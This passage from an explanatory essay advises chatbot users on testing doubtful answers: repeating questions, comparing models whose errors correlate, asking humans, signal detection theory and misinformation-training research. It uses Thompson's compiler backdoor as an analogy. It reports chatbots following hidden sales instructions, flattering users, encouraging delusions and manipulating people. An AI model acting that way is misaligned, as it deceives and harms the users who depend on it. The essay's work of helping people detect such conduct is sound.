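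If the answer changes in a new session, the first one probably depended on something in the old conversation, such as a hint she had dropped. If it stays the same, she can largely rule that out. But the model's own errors and any secret instructions from the company that runs it will turn up in every session. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) had models answer the same questions 50 times each. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models gave largely consistent answers in 77% of the results, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

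Asking a model to grade its earlier answer in a new chat is a worse check than repeating the question, because models tend to favour their own output. For the same reason, a chatbot is a bad choice to settle a disagreement between itself and a pharmacist. Newer models may have the same bias. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability did not reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse.

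### How programmers escaped the same regress

Software raises a similar regress of doubt, and programmers found a way out that uses a second, independent tool. People write programs as readable source code, which a compiler translates into the instructions that a computer runs. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson showed that reading a program's source code is not enough to make sure that the program contains nothing malicious.

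Ken Thompson altered a compiler so that it recognised two programs. When it translated the program that checks passwords at login, it added a secret way in. When it translated its own source code, it added both alterations to the new compiler. He could then delete every trace of them from the source code. Anyone who read that code would find no sign of the alterations, but translating it with the altered compiler would produce another altered compiler.

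He also carried out the attack. According to *Trusting Trust*, a programmer's notes on the lecture, a small mistake in the hidden code made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself, and a colleague noticed. A more careful attacker would not have given that clue.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gave a general answer. The method needs the suspect compiler, its source code and a second compiler from somewhere else:

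1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new version of the suspect compiler, which should behave as the source code prescribes.
2. Use this new version to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, byte by byte, with the suspect compiler.

The new version from step 1 will differ internally, because two compilers seldom translate the same source code in the same way. But it should do the same job as a clean copy of the suspect compiler, so both should produce identical output from the same source code, as long as the compiler always translates the same code in the same way. If the suspect compiler was built from that source code and contains nothing extra, the comparison in step 3 will show an exact match. Thompson's hidden additions would show up as a difference.

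The second compiler can be slow and can even contain traps of its own, as long as none of them would reproduce the hidden code in the suspect compiler. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways to defeat the check. A match proves that reading the source code is worthwhile, which Thompson's attack had put in doubt, but it doesn't prove that the source code is harmless.

The regress about chatbots can end in the same way. A user can test a chatbot against a source that is itself open to suspicion, as long as its faults are unlikely to match the chatbot's. But she can't copy the method exactly, because no source code specifies what a chatbot's answer should be, and two honest chatbots will word their answers differently. Two language models may well also share a mistake, whereas two compilers written by separate teams are very unlikely to share a hidden trap by accident.

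### Ask a different model

A second company's model is a good check on anything peculiar to the first company. If one chatbot has secret instructions to recommend a certain mattress, a rival's chatbot probably doesn't. The rival's chatbot also starts without the old conversation, as Gemini did in Brooks's case, unless the user pastes it in. The user should make sure that the second chatbot runs on a different model, because many companies build their products on another company's model.

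The choice of second model matters. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London in which Grok and Gemini encouraged an invented user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model did not. Brooks was lucky that he gave Gemini a summary instead of starting the whole conversation there.

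Yazan (2026) offers some evidence that a second model helps ordinary users. In a study of people who could use both a chatbot and web search, consulting additional AI sources predicted more accurate answers, but using traditional web search did not. This is only a correlation, and careful people may consult more sources of every kind. Still, it suggests that web search doesn't guarantee a good outside check, since the user has to find the right page and read it properly.

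The more often two models make the same mistakes, the less a user should trust their agreement. Suppose each model answers 20% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 20% of 20%, or 4%, of the questions. If the second model also gets 60% of the first model's wrong answers wrong, both will be wrong on 12%, three times as many.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

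P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

With both error rates at 20%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so the 12% in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The table shows what different correlations would mean for a user, still assuming yes-or-no questions and the same error rates.

| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong | Share of the first model's errors that the second contradicts | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
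|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% |

Real models seem to fall between the second and third rows on many kinds of question. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements, and the errors in their written verdicts had an average correlation of 0.25. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between models from different companies. At those levels, agreement from a second model would cut the chance of a wrong answer from 20% to about 13%. That is worth a minute's work, but it is about half the improvement two independent models would give.

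Disagreement is more useful than agreement. At a correlation of 0.5, the two models would contradict each other on 16% of questions. A contradiction would raise the chance that the first model's answer is wrong from 20% to 50%, so the user would know to look the matter up.

### Why more models add so little

Adding models helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

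effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models had erred independently, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and having the models reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

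Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. (The 60% in the example above is instead how often the second model is wrong at all when the first is.) *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure for legal questions, 87%. A vote among its 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

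Checking an answer with a model from another company gives only limited protection against shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activity instead of their text, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false statements that both models accepted was similar, at 8.9% for mixed pairs and 9.8% for same-family pairs, and another way of reading the verdicts made it slightly higher for mixed pairs. The models' accuracy mattered at least as much as how different they were. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on the same 17.

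All these measurements concern honest mistakes and reveal little about hidden aims. Different companies have less reason to have the same hidden aims, so a second company's model is better at exposing a secret sales pitch than a popular misconception. However, it also tends to agree with the user. If she tells both models what she suspects, both may agree just to please her, and she may mistake their replies for independent confirmation.

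### Ask someone who has not read the conversation

People's mistakes are less alike than models' mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts of 568 events and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while human forecasters usually show correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Kohli estimated that panels of people provided roughly twice as many independent votes as the panel of models. Asking other people is therefore often the best check, although it takes the most effort, particularly when the user doesn't know enough to judge a source.

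The person consulted needs to be competent in the subject. Brooks sent a screenshot of his conversation to Louis, his best friend of 20 years, who replied, "You might be onto something!" Louis and other friends were soon caught up in the story too. When the Times asked the mathematician Terence Tao about the same ideas, he noticed that they blurred the technical and informal meanings of words, which "raises red flags for a mathematician".

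Louis had also seen what ChatGPT wrote, so the system under suspicion could have persuaded him too. It is better for a user to describe the problem herself, in a few sentences, and leave out both the chatbot's arguments and her own suspicion. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* gives similar advice to people who think a chatbot has helped them make a breakthrough. It recommends writing the idea down as simply as possible, without AI assistance, and showing it to other people.

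Asking a human expert catches mistakes that models share, if the expert knows better, and can reveal omissions that the user would not have thought to look for. It fails if the expert is too polite to disagree, answers a slightly different question from the one that matters, or asks a chatbot without saying so. The user can ask how the expert knows. The user may also have trouble finding an expert, as Brooks did. A short factual question is easier to answer than a request to assess a new branch of mathematics, and the user is more likely to get a reply from someone whose job includes answering the public.

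### One doubt taken through every check

Ruth's suspicion that the chatbot hid studies against lower speed limits is a useful example because it is still based on little more than the chatbot's own confession. All the results below are invented.

She closes the chat, saves a copy and writes, "The chatbot left out studies against lower limits because I was in favour." She gives this a 30% probability. She notes that she will raise the figure if important unfavourable studies exist and the chatbot lists them only when it isn't given her opinion. She will lower it if no such studies exist or if her opinion doesn't change the list.

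In the library's database she finds a published review of 14 studies, of which eleven favour lower limits and three found no benefit. The chatbot's three remaining references are all among the eleven. This is only modest evidence that the chatbot is hiding the unfavourable studies, because a random choice of three from the 14 would miss them all 45% of the time. A chatbot that was hiding them would miss them every time, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.2, and her estimate that it is hiding them rises from 30% to 49%.

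She turns off the chatbot's memory and opens eight new chats. In four she pastes her original message, which said she was writing in support of a lower limit. In the other four she asks only what research has found about lower limits near schools. The chatbot names an unfavourable study in three of the neutral chats and in none of the others. If the wording made no difference, all three mentions would fall in the neutral chats about 7% of the time (4 of the 56 possible arrangements). This result makes her doubt much stronger without relying on the confession.

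Next she tries both messages on another company's model, and it behaves the same way. A secret instruction from the first company would not explain the second model's behaviour, but ordinary sycophancy would, as would a reasonable guess that someone writing in support of a proposal wants supporting evidence. The three paragraphs the first chatbot wrote about its strategy remain unsupported.

Finally, she emails a road-safety engineer at the county council and asks which studies a note about a speed limit outside a school should mention. She doesn't say which side she is on or that she has used a chatbot. The engineer recommends the same review, and adds that two of the three unfavourable studies were about fast main roads and have little bearing on a school street. The third tested new signs without police enforcement, and drivers ignored them. Neither model's answer had included this. Ruth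 adds the third study to her note, along with a sentence asking the council to pay for enforcement.

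## Telling better judgement from blanket suspicion

After a morning like Ruth's, many people would resolve to be more suspicious of chatbots. If she does, she will doubt more of their false answers, but she may also doubt more of the true ones. Testing her doubts one at a time won't show her whether she is doubting more true answers, because even someone who doubts everything is right some of the time. She would need to look at how she treats many answers, including those she didn't question.

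### Discrimination and threshold

Psychologists study such habits with *signal detection theory*, which Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces to research on radar operators in the Second World War. An operator had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static, and could miss a plane or report one that wasn't there. A chatbot user can likewise accept a false answer or doubt a true one. The hit rate, H, is the share of false answers that the user doubts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of true answers that she doubts.

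The theory assumes that each answer looks more or less suspicious to her. False answers look more suspicious on average, but there is some overlap, since some true answers sound odd and some false ones sound fine. In the simplest version, suspiciousness follows a bell curve for the true answers and another of the same width for the false ones. *Discrimination*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The *threshold*, c, is how suspicious an answer must look before she doubts it, measured from the point midway between the peaks. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, give the formulas:

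d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. A user with a low c doubts answers readily. If she doubts true and false answers equally often, d′ is 0 and her doubts don't help distinguish false answers from true ones. Misinformation researchers, including Pfänder and Altay, usually count an accepted true item as the hit. This convention leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

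The table uses illustrative numbers to compare three habits. In this example, the chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 90 are true and 10 are false.

| Habit | False answers doubted | True answers doubted | d′ | c | Share of doubts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% (6 of 10) | 20% (18 of 90) | 1.10 | 0.29 | 25% |
| Better judgement | 80% (8 of 10) | 20% (18 of 90) | 1.68 | 0 | 31% |
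| More suspicion | 80% (8 of 10) | 40% (36 of 90) | 1.10 | −0.29 | 18% |

With either better judgement or more suspicion, a user catches two more false answers than before. If she counted only those, she would think both had helped her equally. But more suspicion also makes her doubt 18 more true answers, nine for each extra false one. If she discards whatever she doubts, she now loses 36 of the 90 true answers. She may never notice, because nobody tells her that an answer she discarded was correct.

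The user rejects so many true answers for each extra false one caught because false answers are rare in this example. If half of the 100 answers were false, the same increase in suspicion would lead the user to reject ten more false answers and ten more true ones. How suspicious a user should be therefore depends partly on how often the system is wrong.

Discrimination measures how far a person's doubts depend on whether the answers are any good, so it extends the idea of genuine scepticism from a single doubt to a habit. A chatbot that persuaded its user to distrust everything it wrote would mainly lower her threshold for doubting an answer.

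### Keeping a tally

Ruth can estimate her own figures with a notebook. Whenever a chatbot gives her a factual answer that matters, she writes "trust" or "doubt" beside it before looking anything up, and later checks the answer against a source the chatbot doesn't control. She has to check some of the answers she trusted as well. If she checks only the ones she doubted, she will learn how many of her doubts were right but not how many false answers she trusted, and she needs both numbers to work out H.

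She doesn't have to check every answer. Suppose that after two months she has doubted 24 of 100 answers and trusted the other 76. She looks up all 24 and finds that 6 are false. She then checks 19 of the trusted answers, picked at random, and finds one false. Since 19 is a quarter of 76, she estimates that about 4 of the trusted answers are false. So she doubted 6 of roughly 10 false answers and 18 of roughly 90 true ones, which matches the starting point in the table.

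This estimate is rough. H would have been 100% if none of the 19 answers had been false, and 43% if two had been. Chance can also produce an apparent improvement. A person who still doubts only 60% of false answers will doubt at least eight out of ten about 17% of the time. A tally of this size could show that Ruth doubts half of the true answers she gets, but it couldn't confirm a modest improvement.

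The formula also can't be used with a score of 100%, because z(100%) is infinite. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) used a standard correction for a similar problem with another formula, and it works here too. The correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind. Five hits out of five become 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

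Ruth's d′ also depends on how obvious the chatbot's mistakes are. If they are easier to spot in the second month, her score will rise even though her judgement hasn't improved, so she should compare months in which she asked similar questions.

The average can also hide a bias. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) separate discrimination and threshold from *myside bias*, the tendency to accept claims more readily when they suit one's own views. Ruth supports lower speed limits, so she might doubt 10% of the true answers that favour them and 30% of those that don't. Her overall rate of 20% would look respectable. She can check for this bias by marking each answer as welcome or unwelcome when she records it.

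Hubeny and colleagues also tested whether some kinds of people judge better than others, using political statements in one study and statements about COVID-19 vaccines in another. People inclined to see secret plots were worse at telling true statements from false ones in both studies, and they weren't reliably more reluctant to accept statements. These are correlations, but they count against the idea that suspecting conspiracies protects people from being fooled.

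### Whether training sharpens judgement

Researchers have debated for several years whether training helps people tell true claims from false ones or only makes them more suspicious of both. Most of their evidence concerns news, and much of it comes from an online game called Bad News. Players pose as producers of fake news and gain followers using six techniques, such as impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. Its designers compare the game to a vaccine because it exposes people to a weak dose of misinformation so that they will resist misinformation they meet later. In early studies, players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game than before, but they would also have done so if they had begun to doubt all headlines.

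Modirrousta-Galian and Higham therefore reanalysed five studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19, using a measure of discrimination that doesn't depend on the bell curves. It is roughly the chance that a person rates a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In one study, 96 players went from 0.73 to 0.75, a change well within the range of chance. The players' score for general disbelief, on which 1 means calling everything false, rose from 0.07 to 0.24.

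Some of the results were more favourable to the games. In the largest dataset, from 13,564 players of Bad News, discrimination rose from 0.88 to 0.91. However, the researchers had invented the false headlines and taken the true ones from major news events, which many players would already have known about. In one study of Go Viral!, discrimination rose from 0.86 to 0.89 among players, but it also rose from 0.84 to 0.86 in a comparison group that didn't play.

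Four teams of students at the University of Victoria then ran new experiments, reported in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023). They had 353 people rate 24 false tweets and 8 true ones, play either Bad News or Tetris, and rate the tweets again. Among those who played Bad News, belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in the true ones by 0.51. They didn't get better at telling true tweets from false ones. One of the four teams found a slightly larger effect on the false tweets, but this difference disappeared when the researchers combined the data.

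The best result for Bad News came from a study of 1,002 people in India, where discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) noticed that everyone in that study had rated the same set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, so the later set may have been easier. They repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the sets for about half of them. Neither discrimination nor the threshold changed. This suggests the game doesn't always make people more suspicious, but it didn't improve their judgement in this test either.

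*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for training. It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical overall. Stafford partly accepted this view but noted that all the data came from the group's own experiments. If these shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to spot, repeating it 33 times wouldn't make the result more trustworthy. Panels of similar language models have the same weakness, because the models may share flaws.

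Another large analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, combined 30 experiments involving 30,530 people and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Inoculation and media literacy training did not change how well people told true information from false, but made them readier to call things false. After three to four weeks, people showed some gain in telling the two apart, along with more suspicion. The two analyses used different collections of experiments, and nobody has yet shown which of the differences explains the disagreement.

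Defenders of training also argue that an experiment's design can cause the scepticism attributed to the training. A consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), suggests that general scepticism may be an artefact of showing people more false items than true ones. Someone who is shown 24 false tweets and 8 true ones has good reason to be suspicious, whichever game they play. The statement adds that slightly less confidence in a true but sensational headline may be healthy.

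The statement cites Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024), *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, as evidence for the artefact. They showed people sets of headlines that were between 17% and 83% false, and those who saw more false headlines came to trust the news less. This supports part of the argument. But although the title of a 2023 draft by Altay and colleagues also listed "skepticism in news judgment" as an effect of false headlines, the published title has "overconfidence" instead.

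The mix of items can't fully explain the Victoria results, because the Tetris players saw the same tweets and became only slightly more suspicious the second time, while the Bad News players became much more suspicious. The mix may still have made the game's effect worse, if players had just learned to look for tricks and then saw mostly tricks. A fair test would use about the same proportion of false items as people meet in daily life, which would require a great many true ones.

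Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Sander van der Linden helped to develop Bad News and co-wrote both the favourable meta-analysis and the consensus statement, while Modirrousta-Galian and Higham co-wrote two of the critical papers. The Victoria students, who were more independent, found no gain. Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, tested six short messages on 6,816 people and found almost no protection. On balance, brief training probably improves discrimination slightly at best, and in some forms it makes people more suspicious of everything.

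Paying people to be accurate has worked better. In the analysis of 30 experiments, it improved discrimination without moving the threshold. Van der Linden and colleagues describe an experiment in which the gain came mostly from people accepting true stories that went against their politics. Evidence on feedback, which Ruth's tally would give her, is mixed. The consensus statement reports that feedback improves judgement, but the analysis of 30 experiments found no significant effect. Seabrooke and colleagues summarise an experiment with 2,558 people in which players who got feedback improved by only 0.06 standard deviations.

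### From news to chatbots

People may need different help with chatbots than with news. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) combined studies of 194,438 people from 40 countries. They found that people told true news from false quite well, but were more likely to doubt true stories than to believe false ones. Training them to be more suspicious of news would make them doubt more true stories.

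People seem to doubt persuasive chatbots too little. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 22.3% of people noticed bias when the chatbot was pushing certain books, compared with about 10% when it only listed them first. Treating these as hits and false alarms gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about 1.0, so people discriminated poorly and set a high bar for suspicion. When the chatbot hid its intent, d′ fell to about 0.2. The comparison is loose, since a chatbot that lists promoted books first is slightly biased too. Still, it suggests that shoppers like these could reasonably be somewhat more suspicious, though this alone wouldn't make them good at recognising when a chatbot is pushing products.

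Both groups in the DISARM experiment, with and without warning labels, talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the results can't show whether the labels improved judgement or only increased suspicion. Trust in AI in general had fallen in both groups by the end, after everyone had learned of the chatbot's hidden aim. The belief that AI assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among those who had seen the labels. That might be blanket suspicion, or a reasonable response to learning what chatbots can do. Smith and colleagues themselves caution that poorly calibrated warnings could make people too sceptical. Researchers would have to give some people an honest chatbot, with and without warnings, and count how often each group rejected its good advice to separate the two effects.

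### When to stop checking

More suspicion is sometimes worthwhile, particularly for a user who checks the answers she doubts instead of discarding them. In the earlier table, the more suspicious user doubts 44 answers out of 100 instead of 24. If every check reveals the truth, she does 20 extra checks to catch two more false answers. This is worthwhile if accepting a false answer would be worse for her than doing ten checks. The extra checks would not be worth doing for pub-quiz trivia but would be well worth doing for drug doses, so a sensible user lowers her threshold for doubt as the stakes rise. With better judgement, she would catch the same two false answers with only two extra checks.

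The stakes also determine how long to go on checking a single claim. Let p be the current probability that the claim is false, s the chance that the next check would expose it if it were, L the cost of relying on a false claim and k the cost of the check. Another check is worthwhile when

p · s · L > k

Each check that finds nothing wrong lowers p, the probability that the claim is false, so the next check is worth less. Suppose the claim starts with a 20% chance of being false, each check exposes a false claim 70% of the time and never faults a true one, and a check costs 5.

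| Checks passed so far | Chance the claim is false | Value of the next check if an error costs 200 | Value of the next check if an error costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 28 | 280 |
| 1 | 7.0% | 9.8 | 98 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 3.1 | 31 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.3 | 2.8 |

If an error would mean a loss of 200, she should stop after two checks, because the third would be worth only 3.1. If the loss would be 2,000, she should stop after four, so even a very serious decision rarely calls for endless checking.

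These numbers assume that each check could catch what the others missed. Three websites that copied the same mistake count as one check, and so do three conversations with the same chatbot. If a user runs out of independent checks while the risk is still too high, she shouldn't treat the claim as settled. She can choose the option that does the least harm if the claim is false, such as waiting until the pharmacy opens before she takes the pill.

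It is best to decide in advance how many checks to make. Real checks sometimes contradict a true claim, for instance when an index omits an article. If that happens 5% of the time, a user who keeps looking for a contradiction has about a 40% chance of finding one within ten checks, even if the chatbot was right. A user who keeps looking until something confirms what she hoped can similarly end up accepting a false claim. She should also stop early if no remaining result would change what she does, which rules out further rounds of the regress of doubt.

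### Declining to follow a good argument

Some claims come with a long argument that the user can neither fault nor check quickly. ChatGPT gave Allan Brooks 300 hours of such arguments, about mathematics he wasn't trained to judge. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) defended people who refuse to be moved by arguments like these. A friend had complained that few people have the basic skill of accepting a valid argument's conclusion even when they don't like it. In the Slate Star Codex version, Alexander nodded at first, but hours later decided that spreading this skill would be "a terrible idea".

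Alexander expected to be able to "argue circles around" the average uneducated person. Anyone who accepted every argument they couldn't answer would believe whatever the better debater wanted. According to Science 2.0's *On Applied Epistemic Helplessness*, Alexander reasons that most people, in most fields, find pseudoscience as convincing as good science, and pseudohistory as convincing as good history. They are therefore safer siding with mainstream experts than with whoever convinced them last. Deller reached a similar conclusion about future AI, but Alexander's argument applies whenever a reader knows much less than the writer.

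In signal detection theory, such a reader has a d′ near zero for arguments in that field. Suppose 5% of the arguments she reads for startling conclusions are sound, and she finds 80% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones convincing. An argument that convinces her still has a 5% chance of being sound. If she found only 60% of the unsound ones convincing, that chance would rise to 6.6%. She can't improve her results much by thinking harder about whether she feels convinced, but she can set a stricter standard for acting on arguments that convince her.

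This doesn't require her to call the argument false. She can say that it seems right, that she can't tell whether it is, and that she won't act on it yet. Anyone who can't find the flaw in the regress of doubt should treat it the same way. If it seems to show that calling a pharmacist is pointless, she should call one anyway.

However, the policy has serious drawbacks. In the example, a user who rejects every such argument is right 95% of the time, but she also rejects every sound one, which might include a chatbot's correct explanation of why her two prescriptions are dangerous together. The experts she relies on instead can also be wrong, and nobody would correct them if everyone refused to follow unfamiliar arguments. People may also apply the policy only to arguments they dislike.

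She can reduce the policy's drawbacks by limiting it to fields where she has no record of judging well, and to actions that would be drastic or hard to undo. She can accept an argument for reorganising her bookshelves on its merits, but she should take an argument for stopping a medicine to someone qualified to assess it, so that a sound warning is still considered. Brooks could have admitted that he saw nothing wrong with ChatGPT's mathematics and still waited for a mathematician to read it before he warned the government.
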